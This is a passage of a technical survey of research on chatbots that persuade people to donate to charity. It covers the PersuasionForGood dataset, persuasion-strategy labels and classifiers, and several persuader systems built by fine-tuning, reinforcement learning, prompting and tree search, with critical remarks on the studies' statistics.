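# Persuasive chatbots that ask people for charitable donations

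## The donation task, its conversations and the ten persuasion strategies

A donation-seeking chatbot is a program that tries, over several turns of written conversation, to persuade a person to give money to a charity. It introduces the charity, answers questions, argues for giving and at some point asks for a sum. Researchers call whoever asks for the donation, human or machine, the persuader, and the person being asked the persuadee.

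Much of the research on chatbots that ask for donations starts from PersuasionForGood, a collection of 1,017 typed conversations that Wang, Shi and colleagues presented in *Persuasion for Good* (2019). In each conversation, one person asks another to give to Save the Children, an international children's charity. The researchers planned to study how people ask each other for money and then build a program that could do the same.

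Charity suited this plan for two reasons. The first is that donating means giving up real money, whereas someone who says at the end of a chat that they have changed their mind may just be polite. For the same reason, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured real-money gifts to Save the Children in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, to test whether a machine's advantage in shifting political opinions carried over to behaviour.

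The second reason is that the cause looked harmless. Wang and colleagues call persuasion a double-edged sword, and they chose the donation task as a first step because it is fairly simple and benefits children. They name exercise and environmentally friendly habits as other suitable causes. However, in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) asked several language models to guess from these conversations how much the persuadee had given, and the models often refused on ethical grounds, though less often once the researchers added to the instructions that the data served a good cause.

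### How the researchers collected the conversations

Wang and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. To learn which people respond to which appeals, the researchers first gave each participant a 62-question survey on personality, moral values, personal values and decision-making style. They reduced the answers to 23 scores per person. They then randomly assigned roles to the two participants in each pair.

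The persuaders got tips on persuasion strategies, with example sentences. The persuadees knew only that they would be talking about a charity. Each person had to complete at least ten turns and could write several sentences per turn, and both were encouraged to continue until they reached an agreement. Afterwards, the persuader and the persuadee each typed into a private text box how much they wanted to donate. The money came out of their pay for the task, and they could give no more than that pay. The private box matters because a promise in the chat didn't commit anyone to donate, and many persuadees who made one gave less than they had promised or gave nothing. A second survey covered age, income and similar details.

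Wang and colleagues gave the persuaders a list of tips before the conversations. They describe the strategies in their data as emerging from the conversations, but this is only partly true because of those tips. The data record what crowd workers do after a short briefing, and professional fundraisers may well do something else.

Over two months, 1,285 people took part. Conversations averaged 10.43 turns, and persuaders wrote longer messages than persuadees, about 23 words compared with 16. Of the 1,017 persuadees, 545 (54%) donated something, as did 424 (42%) of the persuaders. There was no control conversation on an unrelated topic followed by the same chance to donate, so nobody can tell from these data how many of the 54% would have given anyway.

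The average donation is much less reliable. Wang and colleagues report $0.35 in a table of general statistics, next to the count of all participants and above the part that separates persuaders from persuadees. They don't say, in the table or the text, whom the average covers. It could be everyone or only persuadees, with or without the people who gave nothing. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's sample conversation, in which the two workers agree to give their "full" reward of $0.30 each. An average of $0.35 is possible only if other workers earned more than $0.30 or some entered donations larger than their earnings.

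The released data point to the latter, at least in part. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) reports a mean of $2.17 per conversation in these data, and $4.05 among those who gave. Labruna and colleagues found values from $0 to $700. A single $700 entry adds 69 cents to the mean over 1,017 conversations, about twice the entire 2019 figure. A crowd worker paid in cents did not give $700 out of that pay, so the most likely explanation is mistaken entries in the text box, perhaps cents typed as dollars. Whether a person gave is therefore a much more reliable outcome than how much they gave, and most analyses of the collection use it.

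### Seven appeals and three inquiries

Wang and colleagues labelled what the persuader was doing in every sentence of 300 of the 1,017 conversations. They identified ten strategies. Seven are persuasive appeals, sentences meant to change the persuadee's mind. The other three are persuasive inquiries, questions that help the persuader learn about the persuadee or build rapport. The table shows a sentence that a persuader typed for each strategy, and the strategy's count among the 4,313 labelled sentences.

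| Strategy | What the persuader does | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Argues from reasons and evidence that a gift will have an effect | "Your donation could … help many young children." | 325 |
| Emotional appeal | Tries to arouse a feeling: empathy, anger, guilt, or involvement in a story | "This should make you mad and want to help." | 237 |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's credentials and record to earn trust | "And the charity is highly rated with many positive rewards." | 779 |
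| Foot-in-the-door | Asks for something small first, and for more after the person agrees | "sometimes even a small help is a lot" | 134 |
| Self-modeling | Announces a donation of his or her own, as an example to follow | "I will match your donation." | 150 |
| Personal story | Tells of someone's experience of giving or of receiving help | "I like to give a little money to charity each month." | 91 |
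| Donation information | Explains how to give, how much one can give and where the money goes | "Your donation will be directly deducted from your task payment." | 362 |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee knows the charity | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" | 167 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for the persuadee's opinions and expectations about the charity or the donation | "What do you think of the charity?" | 180 |
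| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the persuadee's own experience with giving | "Have you donated to charity before?" | 151 |

The remaining 1,737 sentences, 40% of the total, carry no strategy label. They are greetings, thanks, comments on what the persuadee wrote, and the request for money itself. Wang and colleagues did not count the request as a strategy. They reasoned that every persuader has to ask at some point, whether or not the persuadee gives, so the presence of a request cannot explain the outcome, and that requests are so frequent they would overwhelm the other categories.

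Credibility appeals are more than twice as common as any other strategy, perhaps because Save the Children publishes many facts about itself that persuaders can find online and paste into the chat.

Foot-in-the-door fits the scheme badly because the labels attach to single sentences, while the strategy is by definition a sequence in which the persuader makes a small request, gets a yes and then makes a larger request. The examples that Wang and colleagues give are sentences about how much a small gift can do. A persuader might use such a sentence to begin that sequence, or might want only the small gift.

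### Labelling by hand and by classifier

Four research assistants labelled sentences rather than whole turns, because about half of the turns contained more than two sentences with different meanings. Each assistant first coded ten conversations, and they discussed their disagreements and revised the scheme. They then did two practice rounds on five further conversations, after which their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was above 0.70 for every category. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each assistant then coded a separate share of the conversations, so reliability was measured on only a handful of conversations, and most of the 300 had only one coder.

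Wang and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier, a program that assigns each sentence one of eleven labels (the ten strategies plus "no strategy"). It was a neural network of a type common at the time. It turned the words of the sentence into numbers, processed them in order, and kept the strongest signals. It also used the persuadee's previous message, the position of the turn in the conversation (some strategies cluster early and some late), a score for positive and negative wording, and features drawn from the individual characters in the text.

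The full model reached an accuracy of 74.8% and a macro F1 of 59.6%. Macro F1 is the more informative measure. For any one label, precision (P) is the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the sentences that should have the label that the classifier found. The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), which is low whenever either one is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all eleven labels, so the 91 personal stories count as much as the 1,737 sentences without a strategy.

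A classifier that answered "no strategy" every time would be right on 40% of sentences, but its macro F1 would be about 5%, because it would score zero on ten of the eleven labels. Wang and colleagues report a macro F1 of 5.21% for such a baseline. However, the accuracy they list beside it, 18.1%, is the share of credibility appeals, which are the most common strategy but not the most common label. Compared with always answering "no strategy", their classifier raises accuracy from 40% to 75%, which is decent but a smaller gain than their table suggests.

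Most of the classifier's errors involved personal stories, which it sometimes labeled as emotional appeals because stories about oneself tend to contain emotional words. Task-related inquiries were hard to classify because they vary so much. The classifier also confused foot-in-the-door sentences with logical appeals. In "Even five cents can help save children's life", for example, the persuader plays down the size of the gift and also argues that it works. Logical appeals with emotional wording caused errors too. The researchers had designed the classifier to pick the most salient strategy in each sentence, but many sentences contain two.

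Better language models helped only a little. In *Persuasive Dialogue Understanding*, Chen, Ghosal and colleagues (2020) used RoBERTa, a model already trained on a large body of text, and got macro F1 scores of about 63% to 65% on the persuader's sentences. Adding a component that learns which label tends to follow which didn't improve the results. They attribute this to persuasion strategies having no strict order, unlike nouns and verbs in a sentence. The model also repeated earlier mistakes, labeling logical appeals as emotional or credibility appeals and personal stories as no strategy.

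The labels probably limit performance more than the classifiers do. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) reduces the scheme to three labels, logical, emotional and credibility appeal, and compares a GPT-4 model's choices with a human annotator's on these conversations. Cohen's kappa, which like alpha corrects for chance, was only 0.33. If a strong model and a careful human disagree that often over three labels, a classifier score in the sixties over eleven labels is not so bad.

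### What language models now do with the labels

The 300 hand-labelled conversations leave 717 without labels. *Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion* (2025) describes training two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on the labelled conversations, one for each role, and using them to predict labels for the rest. A check compared how similar sentences with the same label are to one another in the hand-labelled and machine-labelled parts. This tests whether the machine's labels are consistent, but consistent labels could still be wrong.

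Petrova and colleagues replaced the ten strategies with 41, grouped into 11 categories, and had three openly available language models label all 10,600 persuader turns. All three models chose the same strategy for only 34.1% of turns, but an expert who reviewed 100 of the main model's labels accepted 84. To compare the new labels with those from 2019, the researchers had to collapse both schemes to three classes (appeal, inquiry, neither), and even then agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.507).

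Their main result is that the categories of strategy used in a conversation explain little about whether the persuadee gave. They fitted a statistical model that predicts donation from these categories, and its pseudo R², a rough measure of fit that runs from 0 for a useless model towards 1 for a perfect one, was 0.015. Adding how positive and how interested the persuadee sounded raised it to 0.082. The persuadee's responses therefore carry several times more information about the outcome than the persuader's choice of approach, though this is partly because a persuadee who sounds keen may already have decided.

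Two individual strategies stood out. When the persuader tried to induce guilt, 32.7% of persuadees donated, compared with 56.0% in the other conversations. The gap was about 23 percentage points with each of the three models' labels, which is reassuring, but the main model labeled 104 conversations as using guilt, the other two labeled about 35 each, and all three agreed on only 16. When the persuader offered something in return, a strategy called reciprocity, 72.2% donated, compared with 52.2% in the other conversations.

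Guilt is linked to fewer donations, but this doesn't show that guilt reduces them. A persuader may turn to guilt because the persuadee is already refusing, a possibility Petrova and colleagues raise, and the timing fits this. When guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 45.9% of persuadees gave; when it first appeared late, only 15.6% did, and only the late group differed reliably from conversations without guilt. Petrova and colleagues also found that the link weakened but remained after they allowed for the persuadee's tone and interest, so guilt may itself reduce donations somewhat.

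Reciprocity has the same problem, and its definition is also a problem. Petrova and colleagues give the example of a persuader who says "That's great!", apparently because the persuadee has just agreed, and then offers to match the donation. Wang and colleagues had labelled offers to match as self-modeling, a strategy with no measurable link to giving in their analysis (a coefficient of −0.02). The two findings may not conflict, since the two studies categorize sentences differently, but anyone who designs a persuader from such a list should read the sentences that were given each label.

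Labruna and colleagues instead used strategies to score texts. Their six strategies come from research on propaganda and news: attack on reputation, distraction, manipulative wording, simplification, justification, and call (a plain push to act or think in some way). For each strategy, a language model writes a short analysis of the text, then gives a score from 1 to 10. A small neural network uses the six scores, along with their average, variance and entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread), to predict how persuasive the text was. Given pairs of arguments from an online debating forum, one of which had changed the reader's mind, the method picked the right one 61% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

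On PersuasionForGood, the task was to predict the size of the donation from the persuader's turns alone. When the researchers asked the language models directly for a figure, the typical error (the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight) was $152, or $102 with improved instructions. With a neural network that used the strategy scores, it fell to $4.63. The improvement is mostly an artefact of the first version of the instructions, in which the researchers told the models that donations could go up to $700, and the models guessed far too high. The neural network had learned the usual size of a donation from 711 actual ones.

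R² compares a prediction with guessing the average every time. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The strategy scores got −0.19, which is worse than guessing the average. By the same calculation, always guessing the average would have given a typical error of about $4.24. The scores therefore have some value for ranking arguments in a debate, but so far none for predicting how much a persuadee gives. Given the state of the donation amounts, it is unclear whether any method could predict them well.

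### Does donation information lead to giving?

Donation information was the only one of the ten strategies in the 2019 scheme with a statistically significant overall link to giving. Wang and colleagues kept only the first labelled conversation for anyone who had taken part more than once, which left 252 persuadees. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to relate each strategy to whether the persuadee gave anything. Donation information had a coefficient of 0.31, where a positive number means that more of the strategy goes with a higher chance of giving. Personal story had a slightly larger coefficient, 0.36, but it was so rare that the estimate could easily be noise. Credibility appeal, which persuaders used most, had a coefficient of −0.11, also indistinguishable from zero.

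Practical details might work because a person who knows exactly how to give and what will happen to the money has fewer reasons to put it off. Psychologists call the sense of being able to carry something out self-efficacy, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which such information made persuasion more effective.

The causation could just as well run the other way, as they also point out. People who have already decided to give ask how to do it, and the persuader answers. In the sample conversation in their paper, the persuader mentions wanting to donate part of the pay and adds that the research team will pass the money on. The persuadee replies that this sounds great and asks whether the donation comes out of their reward. The persuader confirms that it does, so the persuadee's interest prompted at least some of the donation information.

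Assigning roles at random does not prevent this. It ensures that persuaders with a certain style are not systematically matched with a certain kind of persuadee when the chat begins. But once the persuadee replies, the persuader adapts, and the choice of strategy then depends on the willingness that the analysis is trying to explain.

The statistical evidence for this result is also weak. Wang and colleagues tested ten strategies without correcting for the number of tests, as Petrova and colleagues note. If no strategy had any effect and the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result at this level of significance about 40% of the time. The 2026 analysis cannot replicate the test because its list of 41 strategies does not include donation information. The nearest label, for logistics and coordination, is grouped with greetings and goodbyes under conversation management.

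Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) provide newer, indirect evidence on this question in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*. They measured how much better a language model predicts the persuadee's next message when it is also given what the persuader wrote before. The persuader's words usually improved the prediction a good deal, but they helped less after donation information, as if the persuadee's reply followed more from what the persuadee had already written. This would be expected if the decision came first. But the same drop appeared after personal stories, credibility appeals and foot-in-the-door, and the researchers call their reading exploratory, so the finding is at most a hint.

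To settle the matter, researchers would have to choose at random which persuadees hear the practical details, regardless of what they ask. Human persuaders chatting freely will not stick to such a rule, but a program can.

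## How a persuader is built and trained

In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built Jessie, a chatbot that asks people to give part of a $2 payment to Save the Children. They wanted to randomly vary the questions Jessie asks at the start of the conversation and keep everything after that as constant as they could. So Jessie uses only templates and messages that human persuaders typed in the PersuasionForGood dataset.

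### Jessie, a chatbot with a fixed agenda

Jessie runs three modules at each turn. The first labels the persuadee's message with one of 14 dialogue acts, which describe what a sentence does, such as agreeing to donate or asking about the charity. This module is the 2019 strategy classifier, retrained on the persuadees' messages. It labeled 62% of test sentences correctly. The researchers then added rules by hand, some of which look for particular wordings, and accuracy rose to 84.1%.

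The second module is the dialogue policy, which picks Jessie's next dialogue act by following a fixed agenda. Jessie greets the person, asks whichever questions the experiment calls for, and then makes its appeals in this order: credibility, emotional, logical, self-modeling, foot-in-the-door, personal story. Two events interrupt the agenda. If the first module detects an agreement to donate, Jessie stops making appeals and settles the amount. If it detects a question about the charity, how to donate, or whether Jessie will donate too, Jessie answers and returns to the agenda in the same message. When the appeals run out, Jessie says goodbye.

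The third module turns the chosen act into words. The opening questions are templates, so that everyone in the same experimental group reads the same ones. For the appeals, Jessie searches the human conversations for messages that persuaders answered with an appeal of the required type. It compares the words in these messages with those in the persuadee's last message, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere (a method called TF-IDF). It then finds the three closest matches and sends one of the three appeals at random. The researchers considered a program that writes its own sentences, but judged the collection of conversations too small for such varied material.

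This design is easy to control, and it fails mostly at the first module. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 84.1% would mean that Jessie classifies ten messages in a row correctly only about 18% of the time. Most errors do no harm because the agenda moves on whatever the person wrote, but missing an agreement or a question does. One participant concluded that Jessie was a machine because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly". Shi and colleagues think classification errors may have caused this. The search uses only the last message, so it can return an appeal that shares words with that message but has little to do with the conversation. Another participant complained of answers that "really didn't make sense".

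### Fine-tuning a language model on the conversations

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every word that could come next in a text, picking one, and repeating. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small, specific collection of text after it has learned from a large body of general text.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on PersuasionForGood. Their method needs no strategy labels, so it isn't limited to the 300 labelled conversations. They trained one copy of GPT-2 to predict the persuaders' messages and another to predict the persuadees', because the two groups write differently. In a live chat, the first copy writes the persuader's messages and a real person replies.

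Training minimises the following loss for each reply:

L = −[log P(w₁ | h) + log P(w₂ | h, w₁) + … + log P(wₘ | h, w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)]

Here h is the conversation so far, w₁ to wₘ are the words of the reply a human typed, and P is the probability the model gave each word. A word given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word given 0.01 adds 4.6. Training gradually adjusts the model to reduce the total loss over all conversations.

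Researchers usually report the result as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per word. Wu and colleagues got a perplexity of 10.1, meaning their model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. A comparison system that used one model for both speakers got 19.9. The researchers also had 14 evaluators chat with both systems ten times. The evaluators preferred the new system in 65.3% of ratings and said they would donate $0.81 on average after talking to it, compared with $0.54 for the other. The paper describes this as 27% more, but the difference is 27 cents, which is 50% more. These amounts are also only what a few evaluators said they would give, not actual payments.

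Both systems repeated themselves, contradicted themselves and made up facts. In one chat, the comparison system described Save the Children in one sentence, then repeated that sentence when the persuadee asked for more information.

The formula explains much of this. The model gets a low loss by giving high probability to what persuaders usually typed. Many of them pasted in the same description of the charity, so the model gives that description a high probability at many points in the conversation. A perfect model would lower the probability once the description had been sent, because people rarely send it twice. A small model trained on a thousand conversations learns the description more easily than it learns that people rarely repeat it.

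The problem gets worse in live use because h then includes the model's own earlier replies, whereas in training h contained only what people wrote. This mismatch, called exposure bias, means that an odd or repeated sentence becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one.

The training loss is a sum over single words and has no term that penalizes a sentence for contradicting an earlier one. The training data come from hundreds of persuaders, so "I have a daughter" and "I don't have children" are both plausible things for a persuader to type. A model that samples its words can produce the first at one turn and the second a few turns later.

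The loss also doesn't depend on the donation, so the model learns to imitate persuaders who got nothing as closely as the successful ones.

### Refine and Imitate: penalties, rewards and one expert's choices

In *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to repair these faults. They started from a larger version of the two-copy GPT-2 model and had it write ten candidate replies at every turn instead of one. The model picks words partly at random, so the ten replies differ, and usually some are good and some are bad.

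A program then checks each candidate for repetition. It divides the number of distinct words the candidate shares with an earlier sentence by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Would you like to donate" and "Would you like to donate today" share five words out of six, which gives 0.83. A score of 0.5 or more counts as repetition, unless the persuadee asked to hear the information again or has not yet answered the question.

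To catch contradictions, the program keeps a short profile of each speaker with five entries, such as whether the person has children and whether they want to donate. A candidate reply such as "Thanks for your donation" conflicts with the profile if the persuadee has refused. The profile depends on classifiers that label each sentence, and these were mediocre (F1 scores of 0.66 for the persuader's sentences and 0.62 for the persuadee's), so the check misses some contradictions. The final system marked 9.0% of candidates as repetitive and 6.6% as inconsistent.

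The next step is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce those that scored well. The reply that the human persuader typed gets 10 points. A candidate that passes both checks gets 3 if it contains a persuasion strategy and 2 if it doesn't. A repetitive or inconsistent candidate gets −2, and replies longer than 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) lose 3 points. To keep training stable, a cap limits how much a single update can gain by changing a reply's probability. A penalty also discourages the model from drifting away from the original model, since it might otherwise stop writing fluent English.

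Reinforcement learning for dialogue usually requires a simulated donor, a program that plays the persuadee and reacts to the persuader. The researchers argued that a realistic one would be as hard to build as the persuader itself, so they used the recorded conversations instead. After scoring the ten candidate replies for a turn, the program discards them, inserts what the human persuader actually wrote, and moves on to the next turn. The model gets feedback on whether a reply repeats or contradicts something, but not on how a persuadee would have responded, so it cannot learn that an argument might persuade someone three turns later.

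The last component imitates human choices. One expert held ten conversations with the system and marked every acceptable sentence among the ten candidates at each turn. This took three hours and produced 1,077 labelled sentences. A classifier trained on them matched the expert's labels for 79.4% of new sentences. In use, the system writes ten candidates and filters out the repetitive and inconsistent ones, and the classifier chooses among the rest.

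At first the researchers also used the classifier's choices as rewards in the reinforcement learning. This failed because the classifier tended to favour common sentences, so the model learned to produce them all the time.

For the evaluation, 50 people on Mechanical Turk talked to each version and then privately entered how much of their $2 they wanted to give. They also rated the conversation on scales from 1 to 5.

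| Version | Not repetitive | Persuasive | Share who gave | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 3.17 | 2.33 | 50% | $0.33 |
| With filter | 3.25 | 2.73 | 57% | $0.38 |
| With filter and imitation | 3.78 | 2.72 | 72% | $0.62 |
| With filter, imitation and reinforcement learning | 3.50 | 2.98 | 61% | $0.53 |

The full system beat the plain model on every measure. However, the version without reinforcement learning raised more money than the full system, even though people rated it as less persuasive. With 50 people per version, the 11-point gap (72% versus 61%) has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning did harm, but there is no sign that it raised more money either. The reinforcement learning was also very limited. The researchers trained on only 35 conversations, the model performed best after the seventh, and perplexity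 barely changed (from 12.45 to 12.38).

If anything in *Refine and Imitate* raised donations, it was probably the imitation step, which drew on three hours of expert judgment. When this step was added, the average gift rose from $0.38 to $0.62, the persuasiveness rating stayed the same, and the repetition rating improved. Perhaps people gave more because the conversation had become less irritating. The chatbot's choice of replies was still far from perfect. For example, it replied "It is very easy to persuade people to donate" when one persuadee told it that it would have to be more convincing.

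The paper also reports that the full system's results exceed those of the human persuaders in PersuasionForGood. This comparison is weak because recruitment was separate and payments may have differed.

### Choosing a strategy before writing the sentence

A different remedy is to tell the model what the next sentence should do. *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022) argues that next-word prediction alone does not keep a conversation on the persuasive task. In the system it describes, which also looks up facts, the language model receives an extra input c, the strategy for the coming reply:

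P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

Each word from x₁ to xₙ now depends on the strategy, c, as well as on the words before it. The strategy has to come from outside the model, and that system used a preset order of strategies, as Jessie did.

Song and Wang (2024), in *Would You Like to Make a Donation?*, trained a module to choose the persuasion strategy for each reply. BERT, a language model designed to analyze text rather than generate it, turns the persuadee's last message into one list of numbers and the whole conversation into another. A third list represents the turn number. A small neural network combines the three lists and outputs a probability for each strategy. The system then inserts the name of the chosen strategy, between special markers, just before the start of the reply, and a fine-tuned GPT-2 generates the reply. In GPT-2's training data, the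 human persuaders' sentences were labeled in the same way, so it learned what kind of sentence follows each strategy name.

The module picked the same strategy as the human persuader 46.4% of the time. Song and Wang reasonably object that a low match rate doesn't necessarily mean the module chose poorly, because several strategies may suit the same moment. But for the same reason, the match rate can't show that the module chose well.

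Their evidence on persuasiveness is even weaker. Song and Wang trained another model to predict the donation from the persuader's messages and used it to score the generated ones, without having any persuadee talk to the system. The predicted donation was $0.23 for their system and $0.20 for a GPT-2 fine-tuned without strategies. Yet on real conversations, the predictor's mean squared error was 0.176, while the variance of the donations was 0.166, so guessing the average every time would have been slightly more accurate. The error was this large even though Song and Wang had removed all donations above $5. With such an inaccurate predictor, a difference of three cents means very little. The sample conversation also contains familiar faults, such as the line "If you can't donate now, why not now?"

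In *Persuading across Diverse Domains*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2024) thought the main obstacle was a shortage of training conversations. They had GPT-4 write about 76,000 persuasive dialogues set in 13,000 everyday situations. When two copies of GPT-4 role-played a conversation, the result was often stilted, and a copy told to play a rebellious daughter might answer that it was an AI assistant. Asking GPT-4 for a story about two people worked better. Annotators found 96% of these dialogues natural and true to the situation, compared with 84% of the role-played ones.

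In these dialogues, a short passage of reasoning precedes each of the persuader's replies, covering what the persuadee seems to want or fear and which strategy follows from that. The researchers built PersuGPT by fine-tuning LLaMA-2, an openly available model with 13 billion parameters, to write this reasoning before each reply. The persuadee sees only the reply. PersuGPT can make up a strategy to fit the situation instead of choosing from a fixed list, as Song and Wang's module does.

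PersuGPT then went through a second stage of training that used the simulated counterpart which *Refine and Imitate* had avoided. For a given point in a conversation:

1. PersuGPT writes two candidate replies.
2. A second LLaMA-2 model, trained to play the persuadee, continues the conversation with PersuGPT for several turns from each candidate.
3. After each simulated turn, GPT-4 judges which of the two conversations is going better.
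4. The program adds up the verdicts, with more weight on the early turns, and trains PersuGPT to prefer the winning reply.

This teaches the model about consequences, but only as GPT-4 judges them. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 85 of the 100 pairs checked.

PersuGPT was further fine-tuned on PersuasionForGood and then evaluated on the same collection. Its replies got an average human rating of 3.57 out of 5, compared with 3.45 for the human persuaders' replies and 3.29 for those of a LLaMA-2 model fine-tuned only on PersuasionForGood. Annotators rated the replies by reading them, and nobody was asked for money.

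The more PersuasionForGood conversations the researchers used to fine-tune PersuGPT, the fewer comparisons it won when ChatGPT was the judge. Its win rate fell from 82.2% to 55.0%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply rate text in the style of GPT-4, a related model, more highly. Still, the conversations that once made donation chatbots possible seem to have started limiting their performance.

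### Instructing a general model

Developers of most recent systems use a general language model without training it further. They describe the task in a prompt, which is a set of written instructions that the model receives before the conversation.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting*, tested prompting on the donation task when the technique was still new. Their prompt for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, consisted of a few facts about Save the Children and the conversation so far, with a sentence such as "The Persuader uses a logical appeal." before each of the persuader's messages. To get the next reply, the program added the sentence for the desired strategy and let the model continue the text.

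Crowd workers judged that 89% of the prompted InstructGPT replies matched the intended strategy, compared with 88% for a fine-tuned model and 83% for the original human messages. The lower score for human messages again suggests that the strategy labels are unreliable. In live chats with 100 people, the prompted version scored 4.29 out of 5 for being convincing and the fine-tuned one scored 3.77. Their scores for increasing participants' intention to donate (4.15 and 4.00) were too close to establish a difference. InstructGPT cost about six cents per participant. It did not replace the whole system, because the strategies still followed the preset order of the 2022 system. The researchers stressed that prompting only carries out a plan that something else has to make.

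*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) prints the full prompt for its donation persuader, which fits on half a page. The model plays a persuader whose partner has earned $2.00 and can give any part of it to Save the Children. Its goal is to get the partner to "donate as much as possible". The prompt includes one sentence on what the charity does and a note that the research team deducts the donation from the payment and passes it on. It also includes the instruction "Never invent facts, numbers, ratings, or sources." If the model lacks a detail, it should go back to what it knows or to the partner's concerns.

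The rest of the prompt requires the model to choose one item from a list of strategies for each reply and keep the choice private. The list contains the ten strategies from 2019, each with a one-line explanation, and "none" for greetings and for the request itself. Some of the explanations are stricter than the originals. Self-modeling means describing a willingness to help "without claiming an action you have not taken". A personal story is allowed "only if it is true", so a language model that obeys can hardly use that strategy. The prompt also limits each reply to one or two short sentences, under 50 words in total.

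Compared with the earlier systems, a remarkable amount of machinery has disappeared:

| Part of an earlier system | What does its work in the 2026 prompt |
|---|---|
| Classifier for the persuadee's messages | Nothing; the model reads the conversation directly |
| Fixed agenda or trained strategy module | The instruction to choose one strategy per reply |
| Hand-labelled conversations | A one-line explanation of each strategy |
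| Templates, retrieved messages or a fine-tuned writer | The general model, with a limit of 50 words |
| Filters for repetition and contradiction | Nothing |
| Lookup of facts | Two pieces of background and a ban on inventing more |

The two entries marked "nothing" are the faults that took up most of the effort in 2020. A general model still makes such mistakes sometimes, but rarely enough that this prompt includes no safeguard against them. The prompt does ban invented facts. The researchers measured how much their persuader raised but not how often it broke this rule, so the ban is evidence of what they wanted, not of whether the models obeyed it.

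One study with simulated donors compared ways of connecting a model to the conversation, using the same prompt for each. Current models can call a tool, such as a search engine, read the result, and continue reasoning. The researchers defined a tool that sends a message to the donor and returns the donor's answer. The model then handles the whole conversation as one long task and keeps its earlier reasoning in view, which it loses between replies in the ordinary chat setup used for comparison. The tool setup raised the average donation from $0.68 to $0.76 for Qwen3.8-Flash. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the average went from $0.67 to $0.69, which is within the variation between runs.

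Other recent prompts differ in what they specify. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) includes a prompt for a persuader that talks to people about an imaginary $100. The prompt states which of the ten rounds the model is in, that there is no time for long-term strategies, and that the model does not represent the charity. In their study with real money, Hackenburg and colleagues instead told Claude Opus 4.6 to use a single strategy, which was to give concrete facts about what a given donation achieves ("impact-efficacy information"). With that instruction, it raised more than professional canvassers did. Two years earlier, Song and Wang had built a dedicated system partly because, they observed, ChatGPT gave only broad, impersonal arguments for donating.

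Special training can still make chatbots substantially more persuasive on political questions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers trained a reward model, a program that predicts how persuasive a reply will be, and had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. *Refine and Imitate* used a similar method with ten candidates and one expert. This method may help the most advanced models less, because their candidate replies tend to be similar.

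## How the system chooses its next move, and how it is tested on simulated donors

Jessie went from a credibility appeal to an emotional one whether or not the persuadee had liked the first. To build a persuader that adapts, researchers usually describe the conversation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. For the donation task it has four parts:

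- The state, s, is the conversation so far.
- The action, a, is the persuader's next dialogue act, such as an emotional appeal or a request for money.
- The transition is the persuadee's reply, which produces a new state and which the persuader cannot predict with certainty.
- The reward, r, is a number that depends on the outcome, for example 1 for a donation and −1 for a refusal.

The dialogue policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each act in each state. The best policy maximizes the expected total reward, E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less.

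Almost all of the reward comes at the end of the conversation, so a question in the second turn deserves credit only if it made a donation in the eighth turn more likely. A policy that copies human persuaders doesn't need to assign this credit, but people are too inconsistent to copy well. Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, trained several models to predict the next dialogue act in PersuasionForGood, and none got more than 25% right. Accuracy was only 74% even when the models just had to predict whether the persuader would propose a donation next.

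A system can also learn which move to make next by trying different ones on a persuadee and observing the results. Since 2023, the persuadee has usually been a simulated donor. A real person's decision depends partly on things they haven't written in the conversation, such as how much they need the money. The simulation has to fill in these details, and most doubts about this research concern how well it does so.

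### Searching ahead with GDP-Zero

Yu and colleagues built GDP-Zero, which plans each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method used by the programs that beat the best human Go players. No part of it needs training. ChatGPT suggests the dialogue acts, writes the persuader's messages, plays the persuadee and estimates how likely a donation is.

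The program chooses among seven acts: logical, emotional and credibility appeals, a question about the charity, a request for a donation, a greeting, and "other". The researchers left out self-modeling and personal stories as unsuitable for a chatbot. Before each real reply, the program runs a number of simulations, each with these steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the real conversation, the program follows the most promising acts until it reaches a sequence of acts it has not explored. ChatGPT writes both sides of the conversation along the way.
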